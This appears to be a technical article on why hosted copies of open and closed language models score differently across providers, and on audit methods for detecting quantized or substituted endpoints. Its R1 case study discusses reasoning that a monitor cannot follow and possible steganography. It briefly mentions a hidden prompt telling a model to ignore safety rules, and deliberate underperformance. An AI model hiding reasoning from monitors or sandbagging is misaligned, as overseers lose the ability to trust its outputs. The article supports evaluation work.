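Epoch AI ran a similar test with five open models, including gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-235B. It gave each model the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond four times per provider, with the same prompts and settings. Scores differed between providers for every model.

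Many of the gaps came from failed requests. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived, and Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if it still had no answer after up to three retries. If a model would normally answer 80% of questions correctly but a tenth of the questions never get a response, it scores 72%. Epoch AI chose this rule to compare providers, but for its published benchmark results it normally reruns failed requests until none are left. An evaluator who skips that step can mistake an overloaded server for a weaker model.

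Other answers were incomplete. Some providers returned empty or cut-off responses before the model reached its output limit. Others enforced a lower limit than they advertised, even when Epoch AI requested a higher one. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to reach its full score on GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI excluded providers that could not offer that many. A few requests ran past the ten-minute time limit. Occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens, which can also happen when the KV cache is compressed too far.

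When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, the reasoning effort setting didn't reach Bedrock, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high effort. This might also be why Amazon scored only 80% to 83% in the AIME comparison, although Willison had found no explanation and Artificial Analysis may have connected to Bedrock differently. In November 2026, Bedrock had the highest index score of any gpt-oss-120b endpoint.

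The format of the request can affect scores as much as the host does. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most evaluators use on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

Epoch AI also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Hosts tend to fix serving bugs over time, but evaluators often want to test a model in its first few days. A low score from that period is therefore more likely to be caused by a serving bug than the same score some months later.

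Scores also vary by chance. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. A 5-point gap between two hosts after one run each is therefore weak evidence that either has a fault.

### The DeepSeek-R1 case

A faulty endpoint can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions about a model's behaviour. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined whether people could read the reasoning of 14 models. This matters for safety because developers hope to detect harmful intentions by monitoring that reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and two other open models often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers.

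Cutting the reasoning off once it became illegible lowered accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the model was using text no monitor could follow. One explanation the paper considered was steganography, in which the model hides information in text that looks meaningless.

For its main R1 result, the paper used 100 GPQA-Diamond questions without the answer options and sampled three answers to each. GPT-4o rated how illegible the reasoning was. All the requests went through OpenRouter to one host, Targon, whose endpoint was labelled fp8. DeepSeek had released R1 in FP8, so the label did not indicate that Targon had reduced the model's precision.

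In April 2026, another researcher ran the same code through a different host, Novita, which also appeared to serve R1 in fp8. Most of the illegible reasoning disappeared.

| Measure | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers rated 5 or higher | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Answers rated 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
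| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The model gave fewer wrong answers on Novita than on Targon, and with about 300 answers from each host, the 11.5-point gap in accuracy is unlikely to be chance. If Novita had made the reasoning tidier at the cost of quality, the model should have done worse there. The accuracy figures therefore suggest that Targon was running a damaged model, unless Novita was secretly running a better one.

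The gap was wider on the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible. On those, 78% of answers were incorrect through Targon and 48% through Novita. Some of that difference is expected, because the questions were selected for the worst output from Targon's copy of the model.

Nobody has established what was wrong with Targon's endpoint. It could have been careless rounding, a heavily compressed cache or a software bug unrelated to precision. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so the researcher could not compare either host with an official version.

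The rerun also nearly went wrong. Some requests first went to Azure, whose endpoint often returned no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of space while still reasoning. The researcher noticed this and switched to Novita alone. If the original experiment had used Azure, its results might have suggested that R1 often fails to finish its answers.

The two fp8 endpoints for R1 gave very different results, and the 4-bit endpoints for GLM-5.2 ranged from 73% to 100% of the reference. A precision label is therefore not enough to determine whether an endpoint lowers a model's score.

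The paper's author accepted that a bad serving set-up had contaminated the R1 results and that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. The author still thought that models get some use out of illegible reasoning, and that the results for the Qwen model might depend less on the host. The researcher who did the rerun agreed that it had not tested whether the garbled text was better than no further reasoning. The author said that, in hindsight, they should have run capability tests through several providers to see which one served the model properly, instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels.

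## How evaluators confirm the precision a model was served at

Outside evaluators cannot inspect an endpoint directly, so they rely on indirect evidence of its precision. The host's own label is the easiest to get. Statistical comparisons with a trusted copy of the model and questions with known scores provide stronger evidence, but they can miss 4-bit rounding and usually miss 8-bit rounding. An evaluator can be certain of the precision only by controlling the hardware, which is impossible for most closed models.

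### Precision labels

OpenRouter shows a precision label for each endpoint it forwards requests to. Its current documentation, *Provider Routing*, lists eleven labels for formats from INT4 to FP32 and a twelfth for "unknown". A customer can attach a list of acceptable labels to a request, and the router uses only endpoints with one of them. To set a minimum of 8 bits, an evaluator lists every label from 8 bits up.

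Many hosts don't state a precision. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study of hosted models from October 2026, recorded what 37 OpenRouter endpoints stated for two open models:

| Stated precision | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 2 |
| FP8 | 10 | 5 |
| FP4 | 3 | 5 |
| not stated | 6 | 4 |

Requiring at least 8 bits would leave 19 of the 37 endpoints. It would exclude the ten with no stated precision, including one from Qwen's developer, which has more reason than most hosts to serve the model well.

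The right minimum also depends on the model's native precision. For gpt-oss-120b, an 8-bit minimum would reject every host that correctly reports MXFP4 weights.

An accurate precision label doesn't show the cache setting or the quality of the rounding. Willison notes that developers tend to release weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave others to convert the formats, so hosts with the same label can serve a model quite differently.

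### Pinning one host

By default, OpenRouter chooses a host separately for each request. It compares hosts' recent prices, speeds and failure rates, and whether their tool calls are well formed. It sends most requests to hosts close to the best, choosing among them at random. If a request fails, it tries another host. A single benchmark run can therefore mix answers from several hosts' copies of a model.

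Suppose a model scores 80% on host A and 60% on host B. If A gets 90% of the requests on Monday, the model scores 78%. If A gets only half on Tuesday, the model scores 70%. An evaluator who tried a new prompt on Tuesday would conclude that the prompt had lowered the score by 8 points. Asking more questions would not help, because the error comes from the mix of hosts, not the sample size.

To avoid this, the evaluator can restrict the request to one named host and turn off fallbacks, which OpenRouter leaves on by default. If the request permits two hosts, the router chooses between them. Another setting, off by default, limits routing to hosts that support every parameter in the request, which reduces the risk that a host ignores a setting such as reasoning effort. The evaluator should also save the name of the host that answered each request, since that record may be the only sign of a mistake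 in the settings.

Pinning requests to one host does not prevent that host from changing the model. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the same one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers they monitored, a rate of nearly one change per endpoint per year. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models.

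When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer. The other two, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of these changes may have been harmless software updates, but an evaluator who tests a model in March and again in June can't assume the same host is still running the same copy.

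Some published research code calls OpenRouter without naming a host. Some researchers nevertheless think the concern about routers is exaggerated, because careful users already pin a host and large companies have little to gain from secretly swapping a model. They may well be right about the companies, but an accidental fault can lower a score just as much as a deliberate substitution.

### Questions with known scores

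A more direct check is to run the endpoint on a test for which the official model's score is known. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes tools for this. The first focused on tool calls. Moonshot built it because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and users had no easy way to check, according to its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025).

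Moonshot released a broader one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside the model Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a significant share of the odd scores that users had reported came from wrong decoding settings, such as temperature. The company corrected for this in its own API, but still found widespread differences between its service and other hosts. The verifier has six parts:

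| Check | What it tests | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | whether the endpoint enforces settings such as temperature | must pass before the rest |
| OCRBench | reading text in images, as a five-minute first test | 91.0% |
| MMMU Pro | processing of varied images | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 | very long answers | 98.4% |
| K2VV ToolCall | whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format | compared with the official API |
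| SWE-Bench | complete programming tasks by an agent | not published |

AIME is the check most relevant to precision. Moonshot includes it to catch KV cache bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. Each answer can run to 98,304 tokens, so errors in the cache can accumulate. The model attempts each of the 30 problems 32 times, which reduces chance variation between runs to about 0.4 points. A host that scored 95% would therefore be clearly below the official 98.4%.

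The tool-call check measures how well the endpoint's decisions match those of the official API, using a statistic called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Precision* here means the share of the endpoint's tool calls that the official API also made, and *recall* means the share of the official API's calls that the endpoint also made. If the official API calls a tool on 100 requests, the endpoint calls one on 90, and 81 requests are common to both, then precision is 0.90, recall is 0.81 and F1 is 0.85.

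The full set took Moonshot about 15 hours to run on two eight-GPU servers. A host or a large evaluator can manage that, but it is a lot of work before every benchmark run.

A model damaged by quantization can also score almost perfectly on AIME. A 3-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B did so but performed much worse on long programming tasks. SWE-Bench would be more likely to detect such damage, but Moonshot has not released its SWE-Bench check because it depends on a separate sandbox for running code.

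A failed check doesn't identify the cause, though failed answers that all cut off at about the same length suggest that the output limit is lower than advertised.

### A two-sample test, step by step

In a statistical audit, the evaluator runs a trusted copy of the model, sends the same prompts to it and to the endpoint, and calculates whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance allows. This comparison uses the wording of the answers, which benchmarks discard after scoring each answer right or wrong.

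Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this approach to hosted models in 2024 and called it *model equality testing*. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), their main result was that a third of the Llama endpoints they audited deviated from the reference weights.

Their test uses a statistic called *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran it roughly as follows:

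1. Choose 10 prompts and collect 10 answers to each from the endpoint and 10 from the trusted copy, all at the same temperature and at most 30 tokens long.
2. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, character by character, and record the share of positions where they match.
3. Average the similarity within the endpoint's answers (E), within the copy's answers (C), and between the two groups (B), and calculate E + C − 2B.
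4. Mix the two groups together, split them at random and calculate the statistic again. Repeat this 500 times.
5. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, conclude that the endpoint and the copy differ.

If E is 0.42, C is 0.40 and B is 0.41, the statistic is zero, because answers from different groups are as similar as answers from the same group. If B is 0.35 instead, the statistic is 0.12. The random splits show how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

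Comparing characters makes the test sensitive to trivial differences. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on a Hugging Face endpoint, MMD flagged it as different from the trusted copy in every trial. The endpoint had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged a difference in 21% of trials.

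### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues' own test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. It uses the trusted copy to score how typical that answer is.

At each position in an answer, the copy ranks every token in its vocabulary from most likely (rank 1) to least likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer made up entirely of tokens ranked 1 scores zero, and less likely tokens raise the score.

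The copy then generates 100 answers to the same prompt, and the software scores these too. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 73 of them, its rank statistic r is 0.73. The software breaks ties at random. If the endpoint runs the same model as the copy, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because all the answers come from the same distribution.

After 100 prompts, the evaluator has 100 values of r and checks whether they are spread evenly. The test sorts them and measures their distance from perfectly even spacing:

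ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, even spacing would put the values at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of 0.02. Values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, because the endpoint's answers are consistently less typical than the copy's. Four prompts would be too few to draw a conclusion.

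Zhu and colleagues tried both tests on three small models. They varied the share of requests sent to a quantized copy from 0% to 100% and measured how often each test raised an alarm at each share. The table gives the average alarm rate over all shares. A test that raised only false alarms would score about 0.05, and one that always detected even the smallest share would score about 1.

| Model | Quantized copy | Rank-based test | MMD |
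|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Both tests detect some 4-bit copies and almost no 8-bit ones. These results come from everyday chat requests, but on programming prompts the rank-based test scored only 0.14 for the 4-bit Gemma.

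Larger changes are much easier to detect. The rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. It also did better than the other tests at detecting a completely different model.

The failure at 8 bits matters less to an evaluator than the weakness at 4 bits, because careful 8-bit rounding rarely lowers scores by much. A test with answers of at most 30 tokens can miss a 4-bit copy that does noticeably worse after 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

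On live endpoints, the rank-based test found a difference from the trusted copy in at least 96% of trials for Llama-3.2-3B at both Nebius and Novita, and in 31% of trials for Gemma-2-9B at Nebius. When the trusted copy itself ran on a different type of GPU, the test found a difference in fewer than 10% of trials, so hardware alone probably doesn't explain the Llama results. But the test can't distinguish quantization from other changes a host might make, such as different decoding settings.

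If an endpoint's outputs differ from those of the BF16 weights, an evaluator can repeat the test with a trusted local 4-bit copy. A match makes quantization a more likely explanation. A mismatch is less informative, because the host may have used another rounding method.

### Why text alone often misses quantization

Each sampled token gives very little information about the probabilities behind it. If rounding lowers the probability of a word from 60% to 58%, an evaluator would need about 9,500 samples of that word choice from the endpoint, and as many from the trusted copy, to detect the change from text at the usual error rates. Real audits pool evidence from many tokens, but the changes in probability are small, and for most tokens they are close to zero.

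Some endpoints return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. In this example, the log-probability would move from −0.51 to −0.54, and a single response would show both the word and the number. The number varies slightly between responses because the result of the arithmetic depends on which GPU handles the request and which other requests that GPU is processing. Averaging a few responses removes much of this noise.

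Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built their monitoring on this idea. Their software sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates. It collects 10 responses from each of two sources, such as the same endpoint on two dates, and calculates

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two sets of responses, and n is the number of tokens that appear in either. Random splits show whether S is larger than chance would produce, as in the MMD test.

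The researchers altered five models of up to 8 billion parameters in 58 ways each, by training them further, adding random noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. Their method reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while a test based on multiple-choice questions required one in 16 to be deleted and MMD required half. A year of hourly checks with their method would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for MMD.

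The method was not tested on quantized copies. Rounding to 4 bits changes nearly every weight, so the method would very probably detect it, but it would also detect a new GPU type or a software update. It is therefore better suited to detecting a change than to identifying the cause.

Few endpoints support precision checks that use log-probabilities. In one survey of OpenRouter, only 164 of the 710 reachable endpoints returned them. Some hosts also refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

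*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text. The method searches for prompts on which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a low temperature, an endpoint gives the same first token to an ordinary prompt almost every time, but on a tied prompt it alternates between the two. A slight change to the model can then make it return one of them consistently. Rounding also changes answers at near ties, so these prompts are the most likely to reveal quantization.

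The method performed as well as the best log-probability methods, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. However, it compares an endpoint with its own past, so it would not detect a 4-bit copy that the host was already running when testing began.

### Newer audits mostly look for a different model

Most of the audits published in 2026 are designed to detect hosts that send some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) defines the problem as a mixture of the advertised model and a different, cheaper base model, and estimates the share of each. *One Token Is Enough* identifies models from one-word answers. For example, models differ in which numbers they return most often when prompted for a random one. These patterns help distinguish models, but a quantized copy probably keeps most of the original's patterns.

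*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares the answers to each test prompt separately, then combines the results. For each prompt, it counts how often each answer came from the endpoint and from the reference, and a chi-square test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large by chance. The standard form of the rule it uses to combine k prompts is

T = (1/k) × Σ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π), combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

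This rule gives the most weight to the smallest p-values. If nine prompts have a p-value of 0.5 and one has 0.001, the combined value is about 0.01. A plain average would be 0.45 and would hide the one prompt that showed a difference. This weighting could also help detect quantization, which changes many answers only on prompts where the model was nearly undecided.

Mei and colleagues address the problem that honest hosts also vary. Hosts choose different default temperatures, penalize repeated words or add a system prompt, often without documenting it, so a strict comparison with one trusted copy would flag many of them. When Mei and colleagues set the thresholds of MMD and the rank-based test high enough to tolerate such differences, neither test could detect a host that sent 10% of 200 requests to a different model.

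Their own method scores each answer by how surprising it is to the claimed model:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that position under the model's distribution, and σₜ² is the variance. The software first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which corrects for most differences in settings. It then counts the answers with z above 3. In one set-up, an endpoint failed if more than 7 of its 200 answers exceeded that threshold.

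When 10% of 200 requests went to another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees. The previous version of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect.

The method did not reliably detect 4-bit endpoints. Such misses are likely because the method treats FP8 and INT4 copies as legitimate, and its threshold is high enough to let them pass. On answers of up to 30 tokens, none of the eight endpoints labelled FP4 failed more than 1.3% of audits.

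On answers of up to 400 tokens, the three FP4 endpoints for Qwen still passed every audit, while the five for Gemma each failed between 2% and 53% of audits. Precision may not be the reason, because four of those five also did not apply the requested temperature. The one that applied it failed 13.5% of audits, and an endpoint with no stated precision that did not apply it failed 13.4%.

A passed audit makes it unlikely that the provider served a different model, but it does not prove that the model ran at native precision, because a 4-bit copy could have passed too. A provider could also recognize test traffic and treat it differently, which would undermine any check made from outside.

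### Controlling or verifying the hardware

An evaluator who downloads the official weights and runs them can set the precision of the weights, activations and cache directly. This also works on rented GPUs. Customers who rent GPUs by the hour run their own software, so the rental company has no easy way to quantize their models and nothing to gain from doing so.

The main obstacle to self-hosting is the model's size. DeepSeek-R1's FP8 weights take up about 685 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Renting GPUs can cost about as much per token as an API for a large batch of prompts, but the cost per token rises if the researcher keeps stopping to change prompts, because the GPUs sit idle.

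Independent evaluators differ in how much they control the way a model is served. Artificial Analysis runs its own reference deployments, while Epoch AI has compared hosts with one another. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret can use OpenRouter's filter for hosts that don't retain data, but each added condition leaves fewer hosts and may exclude the most accurate one.

Evaluators who host a model themselves can be sure of its settings, but bugs in the serving software, such as the FP8 attention fault on Hopper chips, can still make the results wrong. They should therefore check that their copy reproduces some of the developer's published scores before using it as a reference.

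Hardware attestation could give customers of a hosted service some of the same assurance. A chip that supports it contains a secret key from the manufacturer. When the server starts, the hardware computes a *hash* of the software it loads and signs the hash with the key. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software does. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the expected one. If the attested software also hashes the weight file and the serving settings, the customer can confirm that the host loaded the official weights at native precision.

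Attestation works only if the host offers it and the hash covers everything that affects precision. Attesting the weight file doesn't show whether the cache is compressed unless the hardware also signs the cache setting. Attestation also can't detect bugs in approved software. It would have missed the FP8 attention fault, because the server was running the approved program.

Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a chip, but they are slow. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention that one system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Another system, TOPLOC, needs much less computation because it uses compact fingerprints that stay similar when the underlying numbers differ only slightly. Both systems need the host's cooperation.

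### Closed models

Only the developer and its partners can run a trusted copy of a closed model, so outsiders rely on the developer's statements and on repeating their own tests. Even the developer may take weeks to notice a problem.

Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers at times between August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three infrastructure bugs. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and only began investigating in late August. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it announced fixes on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

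The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and made the system choose poorer responses too often. An evaluator who tested Claude in those weeks could have recorded a shortfall unrelated to the model's ability.

Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That commitment covers switching to a weaker copy at busy times, but it doesn't specify the precision Claude runs at, which outsiders can't check directly.

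The same closed model can also behave differently depending on which service provides it. In one informal test in 2026, a Claude model answered a particular prompt correctly every time through Amazon Bedrock but only about 70% of the time through Anthropic's own API. The cause may be that the services use different chips, but nobody has confirmed this. A single prompt is weak evidence of overall ability, but the difference is enough reason to record which service an evaluation used.

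A large price cut can also raise suspicion that a model has been quantized, because quantization can make a model cheaper to run. Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80% in direct challenge to Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its o3 reasoning model from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. The cut alone is weak evidence, since better software, cheaper hardware or competition could also explain it.

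Scores from before the cut allow a better check. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (April 2025) reports that o3 solved 41% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Both scores are high enough that a substantial loss would show if the same test were repeated. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored below 3% at both settings, so a weaker copy could not have scored much lower. An evaluator who wants to monitor a closed model should choose test questions that it answers correctly about half the time and run them on the first day.

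Outsiders can monitor a closed endpoint much more closely if it returns log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints, but one change in xAI's grok-4 and one in the copy of GPT-4o served on Microsoft's Azure. Finding no change shows only that the model has stayed the same since monitoring began.

For safety testing, the most useful comparison may be between the copy evaluators receive and the copy customers use, in case the developer has given evaluators a weaker one. An evaluator with access to both endpoints can compare them using MMD and log-probability tests, which don't need the weights. Text-based tests would probably miss a carefully quantized copy, so the evaluator should request log-probabilities from both endpoints and run long reasoning tasks on them.

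### What an evaluation report should record

Readers can judge whether precision affected a score only if the report describes how the model was running. A useful record includes:

- the exact model version, its native precision and, for a self-hosted model, a hash of the weight file
- the host, the route to it (direct or through a router), the dates of the test and the host that answered each request
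- the precision of the weights, activations and KV cache, with "unknown" where the host doesn't state it, and whether each value comes from a label, a test or the evaluator's own settings
- the rounding method, serving software and GPU type, where known
- the temperature, reasoning effort, and output and context limits, and any sign that the endpoint ignored them
- the number of failed requests, empty answers and truncated answers, and how the evaluator scored them
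- the results of any comparison with a reference deployment or with earlier runs on the same endpoint

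## Deciding whether low precision explains a shortfall

To attribute a shortfall to rounding, an evaluator has to reproduce it by changing only the precision. Knowing that an endpoint ran a model at 4 bits is not enough, because many 4-bit copies score about as well as the original.

### The procedure

1. Count the answers that were empty, cut off, refused or lost to server errors. Rerun them, with a higher output limit where needed, and recalculate the score.
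2. Run the official weights at native precision on the same questions, with the same prompts, settings and agent software.
3. Run the same weights at the suspected precision on the same machine.
4. Compare the loss in that rerun with the shortfall at the endpoint, both in its size and in the tasks it affects.
5. Switch to a copy served at native precision, from the same host if possible, and see whether the score recovers.

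It makes sense to check for unfinished answers first, because they are easy to find and can account for a large gap. If raising the output limit restores the score, the model can still solve the problems, but rounding may have caused the truncation by making its reasoning longer.

The run at native precision gives a measured score in place of a guess based on trends. The agent software must stay the same, because changing it can affect the score more than careful 4-bit rounding does. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming agents, changing only this software changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

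A software bug can also lower the score of a low-precision rerun. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a copy of Llama-3.3-70B with 4-bit weights scored 17.7%, while the original scored 57.2%. The researchers suspected a bug in vLLM, and the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same copy in different software. A very large drop is therefore worth reproducing in a second program before anyone attributes it to low precision.

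If a low-precision rerun reproduces the shortfall, rounding can cause a loss of that size, but it may not have caused the loss at the endpoint, because the host may have used a different method or have an unrelated fault. Outsiders can't run the weights of a closed model, so they have to report the cause as unresolved unless the developer runs the test for them.

If the official weights also score below the trend at native precision, rounding does not explain the shortfall. The trend may be wrong, the prompts or agent software may be a poor fit for the model, or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

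### How many questions a comparison needs

A model that answers 70% of 198 questions correctly has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 198) = 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. A 2-point loss is invisible in a single run of that size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two models:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

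The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. V is the variance of the difference between the two scores on one question. If each copy answers its own random set of questions, V is about 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and detecting a 2-point loss takes about 8,200 questions per copy. With 198 questions per copy, the test would reliably detect only losses of 13 points or more.

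Giving both copies the same questions lowers V, because a question that is hard for the original is usually hard for the quantized copy too. What remains is the randomness in each copy's answers, plus any real variation in how much rounding affects each question. Repeating every question K times divides the random part by K:

V = ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²) / K

Here ω² is the variance of the real effect across questions, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances of the two copies' answers to the same question. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which ran the same coding agent repeatedly on 128 tasks, attributes about a third of the usual variance to differences between runs. A third of 0.7 × 0.3 is 0.07. If the real effect of rounding also varies by about 10 points from one question to the next, ω² is 0.01, and a 2-point loss requires:

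| Design | V | Questions needed | Total answers from both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, one answer each | 0.42 | 8,200 | 16,400 |
| Same questions, one answer each | 0.15 | 2,900 | 5,800 |
| Same questions, ten answers each | 0.024 | 470 | 9,400 |

Pairing saves both questions and answers. Repeats save questions but cost more answers, so they are most useful when a benchmark is small and nobody can add to it. Miller's own example has 198 questions and two models that agree only moderately on which ones are hard. Ten answers per question instead of one reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (The example contains a slip in the covariance, and the correct figures are about 12.9 and 6.8.)

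Explaining a score on one benchmark is easier, because the evaluator only needs to know whether rounding lowered the score on those 198 items, and variation across other possible questions doesn't matter. Under the same assumptions, 14 answers per question from each copy would be enough to detect a 2-point loss.

When each copy answers each question once, the paired comparison depends only on the flips, which are questions that one copy gets right and the other gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which ignores all other questions. If rounding does no harm, the flips should split about evenly between those only the original got right and those only the quantized copy got right. Suppose 32 of the 198 questions flip. A split of 20 to 12 in the original's favor is a 4-point loss for the quantized copy, and chance alone would produce a loss at least that large 11%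 of the time. A split of 24 to 8 is an 8-point loss, and chance alone would produce a loss at least that large 0.4% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues used about 20,000 questions to detect a loss of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model with an FP8 cache. They also found that merely rerunning an 8-billion-parameter model, or moving it to other hardware or software, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers, while 4-bit weights flipped 12.6%. Questions whose answers never flip can be left out. Removing nearly half the questions in one large benchmark kept 86% of the flips that 4-bit weights caused.

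Agent benchmark scores are noisier. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development agents, 11.5% of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail across two equivalent sets of runs, even at temperature 0. Related tasks also tend to fail together, so ten tasks from one code repository provide less information than ten from different ones. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

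A rerun may find no significant loss even when there is one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, treats two versions as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within a limit chosen in advance. Suppose an evaluator will rule out precision only if it lowers the score by less than 3 points. If the measured loss is 1 point with a standard error of 1.5, the interval runs from −1.5 to 3.5, so the evaluator can't rule precision out. With a standard error of 1, the interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6, and the evaluator can rule it out.

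Kaplan also recommends two kinds of control. The first compares the unmodified model with itself, or with a set-up that should give equivalent output. Any difference beyond noise points to a fault in the test. During development, this control exposed two software defects that would have looked like lost quality. The second uses a copy of the model with a known loss of quality to check that the test can detect such a loss. An evaluator studying 4-bit rounding could often use a 3-bit copy for this.

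### An invented case

The model, host and figures in this example are invented. A developer releases an open-weight model in BF16. A host serves it with 4-bit weights, and an evaluator runs it on a benchmark of 150 long programming tasks, with four attempts at each. It scores 38%, although its results elsewhere suggested it would score 50%. It scores as expected on short tests of knowledge and mathematics.

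The evaluator finds in the logs that 24 of the 600 attempts ended in a server error or at the output limit. The evaluator reruns them with a higher limit and 12 succeed, which raises the score to 40%. The evaluator then rents GPUs, checks that the official weights reproduce two of the developer's published scores, and runs the benchmark in BF16 and again with the weights rounded to 4 bits.

| Run | Score | Change from the row above |
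|---|---|---|
| Expected from the trend | 50% | – |
| Official weights in BF16 | 47% | −3 |
| Same weights at 4 bits, same machine | 42% | −5 |
| Endpoint, after rerunning failed attempts | 40% | −2 |
| Endpoint, first run | 38% | −2 |

With 600 attempts per run and a third of the variance coming from differences between runs, a comparison between two runs has a margin of error of about 3 points. The 5-point loss from rounding is therefore probably real, though it could be from 2 to 8 points. The 2-point gap between the evaluator's 4-bit copy and the endpoint could come from chance, a compressed KV cache or rougher rounding.

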